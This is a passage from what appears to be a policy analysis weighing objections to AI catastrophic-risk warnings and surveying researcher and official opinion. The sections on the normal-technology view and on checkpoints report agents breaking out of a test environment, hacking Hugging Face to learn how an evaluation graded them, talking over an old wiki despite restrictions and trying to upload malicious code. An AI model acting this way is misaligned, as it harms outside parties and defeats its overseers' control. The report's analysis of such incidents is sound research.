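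The headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capacity for catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Only one of the seven estimates for immediate risks suggests that the headlines distracted people from those risks. That estimate narrowly misses the cutoff for statistical significance, and the larger June experiment did not reproduce it. The February result points in the opposite direction, so reading about extinction may have made people slightly more worried about everything. In June, participants in every group thought immediate risks were more likely than existential ones.

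Participants read only five headlines and answered straight afterward, so years of alarming coverage could have a different effect. It is even harder to apply the result to government, because a survey participant can rate one risk higher without rating another lower, but a committee chair with twelve hearing days cannot use eight for loss of control and still have eight for deepfakes. The warnings might, however, persuade the chair's party to give AI twenty days, and then both subjects could get more time. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people attribute human qualities to AI, also concludes that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals but leave open what happens to agendas, funding and regulators' attention. To find out, someone would have to count hearings, staff and grants. Until then, the objection remains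 plausible as a claim about institutions, but critics should stop presenting it as a fact about the public.

### Warnings that serve the companies

Some critics think companies talk about catastrophe to raise money. They argue that calling a machine capable of ending the world implies that it is very powerful, which attracts investors. Houser (2026), in *The Other AIs*, points out that weapons manufacturers and cult leaders have profited from predicting an apocalypse before. She also concedes that the latest round of alarm got more lawmakers talking seriously about regulation.

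Other critics think the aim of catastrophic-risk framing is regulatory capture. In 2023, the prominent AI researchers Yann LeCun and Andrew Ng accused leading companies of stoking fear in ways that would burden open-source rivals. The accusation became more consequential on October 14, 2025, when the White House's AI adviser, the venture capitalist David Sacks, wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also held the company "principally responsible" for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting startups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Sacks was responding to an essay in which Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said he was "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading and compared it to "a real and mysterious creature" (quoted in 404 Media). Clark called the attack "perplexing".

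The *Nature* editorial blamed doomsday talk for weakening calls for regulation, whereas Sacks blames it for a frenzy of regulation. Both could be right about different times and places, but a legislator should not treat either claim as evidence for the other.

Neither accusation shows that the warnings are false. A company that sells smoke alarms has a motive to exaggerate the risk of fire, but the risk is real. The motive makes the company's warnings less informative. A legislator might think there is a 10 percent chance that the danger is real. If a company that profits from fear would issue a warning 90 percent of the time when the danger is real and 80 percent of the time when it is not, its warning should raise the legislator's estimate only to about 11 percent. A warning from a scientist with nothing to gain, who would warn 60 percent of the time when the danger is real and 10 percent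 of the time when it is not, should raise the estimate from 10 to 40 percent. The company's warning is very weak evidence of danger, but it gives the legislator no reason to lower the estimate below 10 percent.

Geoffrey Hinton is closer to the scientist in this example, since he left Google in 2023 largely to criticize the industry freely. The other side has motives too. The technology newsletter Platformer reports that Meta has created four political action committees to fight state AI laws and planned to spend $65 million in 2026. Anyone who dismisses Anthropic's warnings only because the company has an interest in the outcome would have to dismiss Meta's reassurances for the same reason.

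Motive matters most where outsiders cannot check the evidence. In November 2026 the evaluator METR published a report, commissioned by Anthropic, on how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic redacted the evidence that METR had found most useful, saying it could help competitors. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, notes that this happened shortly before the company sold shares to the public. Salvaggio is right to be wary, although one would also expect a company whose claims are true to keep valuable methods secret.

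One way to test the accusation of capture is to look at the rules a company supports. Suppose a testing requirement costs each developer $5 million a year. That is half the revenue of a company earning $10 million but only 0.05 percent of the revenue of one earning $10 billion, so the larger company might welcome the rule. But California's SB 53, which Anthropic supported, exempts companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue. In *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025), the company's chief executive says Anthropic proposed an early version of that exemption to protect startups. The law also mainly requires developers to publish their safety protocols, which seems unlikely to keep competitors out.

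Sacks has a better case against a federal agency that approves models before release, which he calls "a DMV for AI", after the American offices that license drivers. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*, replies that big chains can follow food safety rules more easily, yet San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants. The comparison is a little too easy, because opening a restaurant doesn't take billions of dollars' worth of chips, and losing one company matters more in an industry with only a few leading ones. Amodei himself told his critics that the cost of computing tends to concentrate economic power in AI, though he thinks rules can leave room for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

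Some people who take the danger seriously accuse Amodei of asking for too little. Transformer's *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up* observes that he describes a possible civilizational catastrophe and then proposes to start with transparency laws. That proposal is hard to reconcile with a plan to hurt competitors through strict regulation. It is more consistent with the simpler suspicion that frightening language commits a company to little. In either case, legislators have good reason to give company warnings little weight and to ask who would pay for each proposed rule, but they still have to judge the danger on other evidence.

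### AI as a normal technology

In April 2025, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor offered a fuller alternative to the catastrophic frame in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" does not mean minor. They reject treating AI as "a separate species", whether people expect it to bring salvation or doom.

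Much of the critics' case rests on three stages that a new technology passes through. The legal scholarship site Jotwell illustrates them with legal research. Training a better language model is invention, building a research tool for lawyers on top of it is innovation, and persuading law firms everywhere to use the tool is diffusion. Each stage takes time even if the previous one went quickly, because firms have to reorganize work, satisfy regulators and learn what the tool gets wrong. Models can therefore improve suddenly in the laboratory without causing a sudden rise in unemployment.

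Evidence from the software industry gives them some support. In a September 2026 note, Narayanan wrote that AI was writing basically all the code at many companies. These companies release software somewhat faster than before, but they still need engineers, and the benefits for users remain unclear. The journalist Derek Thompson, who disagrees with the two about safety, accepted in May 2026 that economic data still looked as one would expect if AI were a normal technology.

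Slow diffusion is much less reassuring about attacks, because a gang can use a new model on the day it gets access. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge in *AI as Normal Technology*, the newsletter that followed their essay, that attackers do not have to wait for organizations to adopt anything. Their argument about misuse depends instead on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a capability. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its Claude Mythos Preview model was too dangerous to release publicly because of its cyber capabilities. According to IDSA's *The Making of a Mythos*, an Indian policy analysis, the model had found previously unknown vulnerabilities in major operating systems. Repairs are harder where organizations still rely on old systems that they would have to update or replace, as the analysis says they do in India.

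Accidents inside a laboratory do not depend on diffusion either. In the most prominent of the 2026 break-outs, in July, hundreds of OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face to find out how an evaluation was grading them. Other OpenAI agents used an old wiki to communicate despite restrictions, and some attacked a software repository and tried to upload malicious code. None of this required customers to adopt anything. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, describe their view of these events as a middle ground between cybersecurity specialists and the AI safety community, which has mostly seen a failure of alignment, the effort to make AI pursue the goals people intend. Archer (2026), in *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue*, written with Nobel Suhendra, likewise denies that the machines are rebelling but accepts that they pose risks,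 and a company that has just been hacked perhaps has more urgent questions than the agents' inner state.

In a July 2026 keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) also set a limit on the framework, defending it as correct "unless and until" there is a sharp break with the past, such as one caused by recursive self-improvement. According to Salvaggio, METR estimated in its November report that Anthropic's benchmark scores had improved in one year by as much as they would previously have improved in two, and attributed 80 percent of that acceleration to AI help with coding. If that estimate is right, AI added about 0.8 of a year's progress, which is a large effect but far smaller than the tenfold speedup in *AI 2027*'s scenario for mid-2027. METR stressed that its estimate was very uncertain.

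Narayanan expects people to remain a bottleneck in research, because some of the work is hard to specify as a task and hand over. He also thinks this is good for safety, since it gives people chances to notice and correct mistakes. Those chances could disappear in a fully closed loop, where AI builds its successors without people. Narayanan considers such a loop a better target for regulation than the amount of computing power used in training. On this point Narayanan, a leading critic of superintelligence talk, is close to Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, who wants limits on the same process.

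They still disagree about most other forms of control. Kapoor and Narayanan call a government intervention "extraordinary" to the extent that it responds to anticipated harm, restricts people who would not themselves cause the harm, and bypasses normal lawmaking. The more of these features a measure has, the stronger the justification they want for it. By this test, limiting access to dangerous models, as governments limit access to bomb materials, would need a strong justification. It also might not work, since rival states can match the best models within months. Kapoor and Narayanan would rather spend on resilience, or defenses spread across society, and they accept testing before release if it gives defenders time to prepare.

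In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, Thompson (2026) asks whether AI is a normal technology. As Kapoor and Narayanan report his view, he thinks it is not when even its developers cannot predict which dangerous abilities will appear. This unpredictability makes resilience difficult, because it is hard to fund defenses against an ability nobody has seen. It also makes licensing difficult, because an examiner has to know what to test for. The normal-technology view holds up well against predictions of overnight economic collapse. It offers much less reason to relax about cyberattacks or about what happens inside the laboratories, and Narayanan and Kapoor do not claim otherwise.

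### Evidence too speculative for a law

Critics such as the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell mainly object that advocates are guessing. Mitchell called the claim that AI could escape control and destroy humanity "very unlikely and speculative", and doubted that a superintelligent system would fail to care about human values. Newport goes further in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, arguing that Anthropic and OpenAI are unable to create superintelligence. He wrote it in September 2026, after Anthropic employees had warned that AI could kill billions of people within years.

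*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) answers the *Nature* editorial and other dismissals by asking how people manage risk in general, and why they should have to choose between caring about near and distant risks from AI. Officials prepare for many disasters they do not expect. This is a good reply to someone who wants to ignore the subject until a catastrophe is likely, but it does not help a legislator decide how much to spend.

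Some skeptics accept that a dangerous superintelligence is possible but expect people to stop it in time. Swoboda and colleagues call this the checkpoints argument. Its supporters say that an AI would depend on people for power and chips, and could not take over until the economy ran without human workers. They add that long before then, governments could switch it off or refuse to give it weapons. In the psychologist Steven Pinker's version, the answer to the danger of a doomsday computer is "don't build one".

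Swoboda and colleagues distinguish the checkpoints before a superintelligence exists from those after. They doubt that the later ones would work, because a system better than people at planning and persuasion could presumably earn money, deceive its operators and get others to supply what it needs. This reply derives the machine's abilities from its definition, so it will not persuade Newport, who denies that such a machine is coming. The earlier checkpoints are more promising, but they help only if somebody uses them. A ban on building superintelligence would be one way to follow Pinker's advice, and MIRI has been asking for one.

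The Hugging Face incident offers evidence for both sides. OpenAI's controls failed at the first checkpoint, when the agents got out of a supposedly closed environment, but the company intervened at a later one. Kahn reports that it stopped parts of its training for two weeks and kept some of its largest runs on hold while it added monitoring. However, this happened only after the agents had broken into another company, and the systems involved were far weaker than a superintelligence.

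A related argument is that the danger comes from human failings such as carelessness, greed and gullibility. If every AI disaster requires a human mistake, governments could prevent disasters by correcting ordinary mistakes, without studying machine takeovers. Swoboda and colleagues agree that correcting such mistakes would prevent many harms. But they object that the argument becomes empty if its defenders count every possible cause as a human failing, including the decision to let AI do research unsupervised. Officials would still need to know which mistakes matter most, and they might have to study takeover scenarios to find out.

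The word "speculative" covers claims with very different support. Documented incidents show that AI agents can break out of a test environment and attack outside companies. Some developers also consider their own models dangerous. Before its release, OpenAI's Astra model posed "critical" cybersecurity risks under the company's own safety framework. The claim that a future system would try to kill everyone, and could, still rests on theory. A critic can fairly ask for stronger evidence before a government bans a line of research than before it requires companies to report incidents. In 2023 it was reasonable to call most of these risks hypothetical. By late 2026, that description fits extinction much better than milder forms of loss of control.

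### Handing the lead to China

Sacks also argues that an AI regulator would leave models waiting in long queues and "handicap the U.S. relative to China", which would not accept the same limits. President Trump said at the United Nations in September 2026 that whoever wins "super intelligence" wins.

How much a rule would reduce the American lead depends on what it delays. If American companies are six months ahead of China and a law adds a month of testing before each public release, customers wait a month, but the lead in development stays at six months as long as companies can keep training the next model during the tests. If a company has to pass the tests before it may start the next model, four generations of models add up to four months of delay, and the lead shrinks to two. A two-year American halt that China ignored would turn a six-month lead into an eighteen-month deficit. The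 objection is therefore serious against a unilateral halt, moderate against a slow licensing office, and weak against transparency rules.

Amodei replied in his 2025 statement that a state law applying only to the largest companies threatens the American lead much less than selling China advanced chips that it cannot make itself. He says Anthropic gave up significant revenue by refusing to serve companies under Chinese control. But chip restrictions also benefit Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers, so his motive deserves the same caution as Sacks's. Kapoor and Narayanan consider chip controls a modest and reasonable way to keep a lead but doubt that the controls can stop dangerous capabilities from spreading.

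Kahn adds that China already has stricter rules than the United States on labeling AI-generated content. This shows that China is willing to regulate AI, but not that it would slow development of its best models. His other example, that the United States won the cold war while regulating nuclear material fairly strictly, is more relevant. Senator Mark Warner takes a similar position in remarks that thezvi quotes in *AI #179 Part 2*. He wants America to win the race, but not by going at full speed with "no guardrails at all".

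Winning the race to build superintelligence is valuable only if the winner can control it. If the first country to build one loses control of it, a six-month lead means the disaster happens six months earlier. People who reject that scenario can reasonably want to go as fast as possible, but they are then relying on an answer to the first of the four questions, whether the risk is real, and the rivalry with China is not evidence either way. The rivalry is still a strong argument against acting alone on measures severe enough to lose the lead.

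### Critics who want opposite laws

Two of these objections undermine each other. If superintelligence is a fairy tale, there is little reason to fear that China will build it first, and if AI spreads slowly through an economy, a few months' lead in developing it should matter less than how well a country uses it. Anyone who believes that the first to build superintelligence takes everything already accepts much of what Yudkowsky and Soares say about its power. Sacks seems to accept some of it, since he objects to Amodei's plans on the grounds that frontier AI is "too powerful to centralize".

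The critics also disagree about regulation. Oldenburg and Papyshev found that accelerationists reject it, while critical scholars generally favor it and helped shape the European Union's AI Act, although some of these scholars doubt that reform can work. Critics even differ over the label "normal technology," which the education writer Audrey Watters rejects in *Refusing "Normal Technology"* (2026).

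A bill to license frontier models might lose the vote of a senator who agrees with Sacks, because it regulates too much, and of a senator who agrees with Gebru, because it does nothing about discrimination. The sponsor could win over the senator who agrees with Gebru by adding liability for biased hiring software, but that would give the other senator another reason to vote no.

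## What surveys and statements show about technologists

Surveys of thousands of AI researchers have found that half see at least a 5 percent chance that AI will cause human extinction or something similar, but that only 3 percent name existential risk as their main worry about AI. Advocates and critics can therefore both cite accurate figures to lawmakers. The findings are compatible, because someone who gives catastrophe a 5 percent chance may still worry more about fraud, which is already happening.

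### The AI Impacts survey

The 5 percent figure comes from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues. In October 2023 the research group AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 of them, about 15 percent, took part.

The survey asked respondents to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and to divide 100 percent probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity. The median answer for the worst outcome, "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", was 5 percent, and 38 percent of respondents gave it at least 10 percent. Sixty-eight percent thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists gave the extremely bad outcome at least a 5 percent chance. It would be hard to sort such people into believers in catastrophic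 risk and skeptics.

Respondents also disagreed about how fast AI should progress. When Grace and colleagues asked which pace over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 35 percent chose slower, 27 percent chose the current speed and 39 percent chose faster. They agreed more about AI safety research, which 70 percent wanted society to prioritize more.

Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the year by which respondents saw an even chance of such machines moved from 2060 to 2047, while the share giving at least a 10 percent chance to an extremely bad outcome fell from 48 to 38 percent. Researchers expected powerful AI sooner but, if anything, thought it slightly less likely to end in disaster, so legislators cannot infer how dangerous researchers think AI is from how soon they expect it.

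Some scientists object to the survey. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part after reading the questions, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. He objected that many of the questions took an "AI-doomer" perspective. If many skeptics declined too, the results would exaggerate researchers' concern.

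Grace's *FAQ* gives good reasons to doubt that this happened on a large scale. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", AI Impacts paid people to respond, and 95 percent of those who answered any question reached the end. Respondents who had hardly thought about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5 percent. This evidence addresses the worry about who took part better than it addresses Dietterich's complaint about framing, since people can finish a questionnaire without thinking its questions are the right ones.

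The 2023 results are now three years old. AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024, but Grace still described the 2024 results as "coming soon" after the 2023 paper appeared in a journal in October 2025.

### How wording and averages change the headline

AI Impacts also asked each respondent one of three more direct questions about extinction. It asked 1,321 people for the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity, and the median answer was 5 percent. It asked another 661 people for the probability that human inability to control advanced AI would cause the same result, and the median answer was 10 percent.

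In an AI Impacts survey, respondents who were asked about losing control of AI gave a higher probability that humanity would be destroyed than respondents who were asked about AI advances in general. Losing control is only one way AI advances could destroy humanity, so it cannot be more likely than all the ways together. AI Impacts assigned the versions of the question at random, so the difference probably comes from the wording or from chance. Perhaps naming a mechanism makes a disaster easier to imagine.

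The doubling also reflects only a small shift in answers. In the first group, 47 percent of people gave a probability of at least 10 percent, compared with 51 percent in the second. Because people tend to answer in round numbers such as 5 and 10, this difference of four percentage points was enough to move the median from 5 to 10 percent.

The choice of average matters even more. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives a mean of 16.2 percent for the first version. Suppose five researchers answer 1, 2, 5, 20 and 60 percent. The median is 5 percent and the mean is 17.6 percent, mainly because of the 60. If that answer were 95 instead, the mean would rise to 24.6 percent and the median would not change. The median better reflects what a typical researcher thinks. An official who considers each researcher equally likely to be right has a reason to use the mean,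 but then a few very worried people have a large influence on the result.

The survey question covered permanent disempowerment as well as extinction, so it is also inaccurate to report the result as "a 5 percent chance of extinction." Grace acknowledges that nobody knows how much of the probability respondents assigned to literal extinction, and that it may be a small part.

A different experiment casts doubt on whether people have a stable number in mind. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) describes how the institute once asked people for the chance of human extinction by 2100. When they answered in percentages, the median was 5 percent. When they answered in the form "1 in X", after seeing examples such as the odds of being struck by lightning, the median was roughly 1 in 15 million, about 750,000 times lower. Grace replies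 that she knows of only one case of this effect, and that someone who means a millionth of a percent would more naturally write 0 or 1 than 5. She is probably right that most of the researchers did not mean a tiny probability. It would still be worth asking AI researchers in both formats, because the answer could decide whether an expensive law looks justified.

### Other questions and other experts

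The critic's 3 percent comes from O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*. In June and July 2024 they emailed 99,516 authors of AI papers and obtained 4,260 usable responses, or about 4 percent. They report a response rate of 7.6 percent, which includes everyone who started the survey. They asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and sorted the written answers into categories. Malicious use came first with 11 percent, followed by incorrect or inappropriate use with 10 percent, misinformation with 9 percent and jobs with 7 percent. Existential risk accounted for 3 percent, and AI alignment and control for another 4 percent.

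O'Donovan and colleagues argue that asking for probabilities of extinction hides the variety of researchers' concerns, and an open question does let people answer in their own terms. But it measures which worry people put first and reveals little about how likely they think the others are. It may also understate concern about catastrophe, because someone whose greatest fear is a terrorist with an AI-designed virus would fit under malicious use. The low response rate makes either number uncertain, and O'Donovan and colleagues did less than AI Impacts to find out whether people who didn't respond held different views.

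Since June 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute has repeatedly surveyed the same panel of AI scientists, company leaders, policy researchers and economists. The panel also includes "superforecasters", people with unusually accurate records in forecasting tournaments. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first surveys and wrote out their reasons.

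In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel how likely AI was, by 2100, to kill more than 10 percent of the world's population within a five-year period. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that the experts' median estimate was 2 percent if AI remains a capable assistant in 2030, and 10 percent if by then it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that faster progress leaves society less time to adapt, but disagreed about whether smaller disasters would frighten governments into acting before a huge one.

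The panel considered smaller harms more likely. The median expert saw a 62 percent chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage, and the median superforecaster saw a 70 percent chance. Members of the public put it at 35 percent. California's SB 53 uses a similar threshold for deaths, so a legislator who finds extinction far-fetched could still conclude from the experts' forecast that a disaster of the size the law describes is more likely than not.

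The next table compares estimates for the largest disasters. Its first two rows come from a 2022 forecasting study that Grace and colleagues summarize.

| Who answered | What they estimated | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts, 2022 | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| AI authors, 2023 | AI causes extinction or severe disempowerment, at any time | 5% |
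| Expert panel, 2026, slow progress | AI kills more than 10% of people by 2100 | 2% |
| Expert panel, 2026, rapid progress | AI kills more than 10% of people by 2100 | 10% |
| AI safety leaders, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | 25% |
| Audience at a Harvard event on AI risk | AI causes extinction or severe disempowerment | 40–60% |

The 59 AI safety leaders answered before attending a summit on existential risk in February 2026. People seldom become leaders in that field unless they already think the danger is serious, so their 25 percent estimate reflects advocates' views and is weak evidence of what AI researchers in general think. Even within this group, people's answers did not all mean the same thing. One person put the chance of extinction below 10 percent but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, and thought that disempowerment might not make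 the future bad. The Harvard audience had chosen to attend a talk about AI risk and gave its estimates before the talk began.

In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, which O'Donovan and colleagues describe, 1,013 AI experts were more optimistic about the technology than the public was, but both groups wanted more regulation. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a similar gap in optimism in the institute's spring 2026 panel, where 57.5 percent of experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over 20 years, compared with 42 percent of the public. A witness who tells Congress that AI will do more good than harm may therefore still support regulation.

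Support among researchers for slowing AI may also be growing. In November, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported on a new survey in which more than half of the researchers questioned favored slowing or stopping frontier AI development. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 35 percent of respondents preferred slower progress. The comparison is suggestive at best, because the 2023 question was about all AI progress and did not offer the option of stopping.

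### Where experts part ways

Researchers who read the same papers and use the same models can still differ by a factor of a hundred in their estimates of the danger. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, looked for the reasons in 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, a series of long interviews, many with AI researchers and executives. They had language models break each guest's remarks on AI risk into conclusions and supporting premises, including unstated ones. The models then compared optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk by different speakers, 9,182 pairs in all, to find "root" disagreements, those that did not follow from another disagreement.

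| Type of premise | Share of all premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Causal claims | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Current facts | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Values | 16.6% | 11.1% |

Definitions made up the small remainder. Forecasts were only about a tenth of what the guests said but a quarter of their disagreements. The guests seldom argued about the present state of AI.

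Koçak and colleagues compare Yann LeCun with the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks controlling a superintelligence forever is as impossible as building a perpetual motion machine. Both consider human extinction unacceptable. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually, so that people can develop countermeasures along the way, as they did with spam filters. Yampolskiy expects systems that modify themselves and thinks a single failure could be final. They disagree about a forecast (how suddenly dangerous abilities will arrive) and a causal claim (whether people could recover from a failure).

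Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, found a similar division with a questionnaire. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe.) Field emailed 1,090 people with research or professional experience in machine learning, and 111 (10 percent) replied. Their beliefs tended to cluster around two views of AI. Those who saw future AI as a controllable tool tended to think that people could switch off a misbehaving system and that others overstated the risks. Those who saw it as an uncontrollable agent expected advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves.

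Many respondents did not fit into either cluster. While 77 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, 43 percent agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least 20 percent must have agreed with both statements. Someone who thinks the chance of catastrophe is 1 percent, but often hears that it is 50 percent, could reasonably hold both views.

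Field also found that the least worried respondents knew the least about AI safety research. Of all respondents, 63 percent had either never heard of "instrumental convergence" or only heard of it. This is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all find it useful to stay running and gain resources. Field suggests explaining such concepts first when communicating about safety. But worry could also lead to knowledge, since people who already fear a catastrophe have more reason to read about it. Most of the safety researchers in the sample had also taken part in the same fellowship program as Field, so they are a narrow group for judging what safety researchers think.

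The podcast study is limited because one host chose all the speakers and language models did most of the analysis. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments, and neither had any reservation about 196 of them. But unstated premises are harder to check, and speakers left values unstated more often than any other kind of premise. Koçak and colleagues point out that an earlier project, which brought opposing experts together for months of discussion, also traced their disagreement to forecasts and causal models. The experts' views barely converged.

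The study is also about whether AI is dangerous. Values probably matter more in choosing a law, for instance in deciding whether a 1 percent risk justifies delaying new medicines by five years.

### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

Surveys mostly reach university researchers, who may not know what is happening inside AI companies. On July 28, 2026, employees of those companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", which thezvi reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signers warned that AI companies might soon automate AI research, and that capabilities could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the systems. Because no company or country could easily slow down alone, they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

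The letter asks for a way to slow automated research that could be used later, but The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* stresses that it calls for neither a stop nor a pause. It is more specific than the 2023 statement on extinction and much milder than the 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence. It is also milder than the warnings that followed in September. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, reports that Paul Christiano wrote that month of a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

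Fortune (2026) counted more than 1,200 signers a day after publication, and the software developer Simon Willison later gave a total of 1,324. A copy of the list from the first day, which akrolsmir (2026) posted as *Pacing the Frontier*, has 1,134 signers, 267 of them anonymous. Anthropic employed 533 of the 1,134, OpenAI 330, Google 191, Meta 62, and all other companies 18.

The signers include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind are not among the executives at the top of the list, but their absence is only weak evidence of opposition. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman had discussed the "need" to slow AI development, and one of the Google signers wrote that Hassabis had publicly supported having the ability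 to slow down.

A signature shows that someone was willing to endorse the text in public, or at least to let the organizers count them. The comments that 70 people left show how much the signers still disagreed about:

- Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the current pace was dangerous yet, but wanted the option to slow down.
- David Clyde of OpenAI feared every path he could see that did not include a negotiated slowdown soon.
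- Danny Sawyer of Google thought that pacing could do more harm than good, and signed because a planned attempt would be better than a panicked one.
- Francesca Surraco of Anthropic wanted binding regulation immediately, and mentioned jobs, democracy and the environment as well as safety.
- Dylan Moore of OpenAI wanted the United States to keep its lead and avoid slowing down while competitors advanced.

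John Schulman of the AI company Thinking Machines, the first name on the list, would prefer the companies to design the tools voluntarily before the government steps in, according to The Decoder. An official could not safely predict how any of the six would testify on a licensing bill.

The number of signatures cannot show what share of employees agree. If 500 people sign at a company with 5,000 employees, perhaps the other 4,500 disagree, or perhaps most of them never saw the letter or did not want to upset a manager. Survey researchers deal with this problem by choosing whom to ask and recording who does not answer. The large number of signers from Anthropic could mean that its staff are more worried, that colleagues there encouraged one another, or that signing felt safer after the chief executive had signed. People can also collect signatures for different causes. Willison describes another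 letter from the same summer, on open-weight models, that praised the open-source software tradition and that Anthropic did not sign.

The letter is more useful as testimony. Nicholas Joseph, who leads the first stage of model training at Anthropic, wrote that AI models were doing more of his team's work every month and had significantly sped up its progress, which few outsiders can observe directly. His account deserves the same caution as other warnings from AI companies, but a thousand employees asked for a way to slow their own industry, which is at least not the reassurance one would expect from a sales pitch.

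Some officials have gone further than the letter. In a September letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), lawmakers who led work on three state laws on frontier AI safety called coordinated efforts to pace AI "likely the only mechanisms capable of preventing such a catastrophe" and urged the companies to work together. Hadfield and Sawyer had endorsed preparing such a mechanism, but neither had said it was the only one that could work.

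### What an official can infer from a divided field

Every median in the table is high enough to justify the $50 billion law in the earlier example, if the law reduces extinction risk by a tenth. The law breaks even at a starting risk of about 1 in 9,000, and the superforecasters' median of 0.38 percent, the lowest in the table, is about 34 times higher. An official who opposes the law because the risk is too small is more skeptical than the typical member of any of these groups, unless the official trusts the 1-in-15-million answer from the experiment with odds. Doubt that the law would reduce the risk by a tenth would be a better reason to oppose it, but none of these surveys measured the law's likely effect on the risk.

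The experts' record on timing suggests that officials should plan for faster progress than the median forecast. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's experts predicted the length of software task, measured by the time a human expert would need, that AI could complete with 80 percent reliability by the end of the year. Their median forecast was 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR reported a model that could manage 3.1 hours. This is only one forecast, and people who are too cautious about software progress may still be right about extinction, but it is a reason not to rely on having decades to prepare.

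Researchers have less authority on which law to pass than on technical questions. Someone who trains models may know a lot about whether a test can detect deception but very little about whether a licensing office would favor large companies. A legislator could ask technical witnesses about the test and economists or former regulators about the licensing office.

When two technical witnesses disagree, a legislator can ask both of them the Federation of American Scientists' question about what evidence would change their minds. LeCun might name a serious failure that nobody could contain, and Yampolskiy might name a self-improving system that stayed under control through repeated attempts to make it misbehave. If they give answers like these, the government can pay for some of the tests and invite them back. If one of them says that no evidence would count, the legislator has reason to give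 that witness less weight.

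## What surveys and records show about officials and legislators

Officials in the United States broadly want government to regulate AI, but researchers have rarely asked them about catastrophe. The best evidence comes from a survey of local officials, a survey of national security practitioners and a study of public statements by members of Congress. Of these groups, only the national security practitioners estimated how likely a disaster is, and most of them do not vote on laws.

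### Local officials before and after ChatGPT

*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports two surveys of elected officials from American counties, municipalities and townships. The first was in spring 2022 and the second in spring 2023, after OpenAI had released ChatGPT. The nonprofit CivicPulse drew random samples from places with more than 1,000 residents, and 524 officials completed the first survey and 504 the second. The samples were separate, so the results show how local officials' views changed as a group but not whether any individual official changed their mind.

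Across both years of the survey, 83 percent of the officials thought AI would increase surveillance between 2025 and 2050, 69 percent expected more misinformation, and 53 percent thought it would weaken American democracy, but 62 percent expected faster innovation. Hatz and colleagues did not ask about extinction or loss of control. Their closest question was about war between great powers, which 56 percent thought AI would make more likely, while 24 percent said they didn't know.

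The share of officials who agreed that the government should regulate AI rose from 56 percent in 2022 to 74 percent in 2023. It rose from 75 to 84 percent among Democrats and from 43 to 68 percent among Republicans. The gap between the parties fell from 32 points to 16, although the difference between the two parties' shifts was not statistically significant.

The evidence that officials wanted more regulation because they had become more afraid is mixed. In the main analysis, Hatz and colleagues found no significant change in any of the specific effects that officials expected by 2050. But officials became more pessimistic about AI's overall effect on the country up to 2100. The share who said it would be good fell from 37 percent in 2022 to 22 percent a year later, while the share who said it would be bad rose from 35 to 55 percent.

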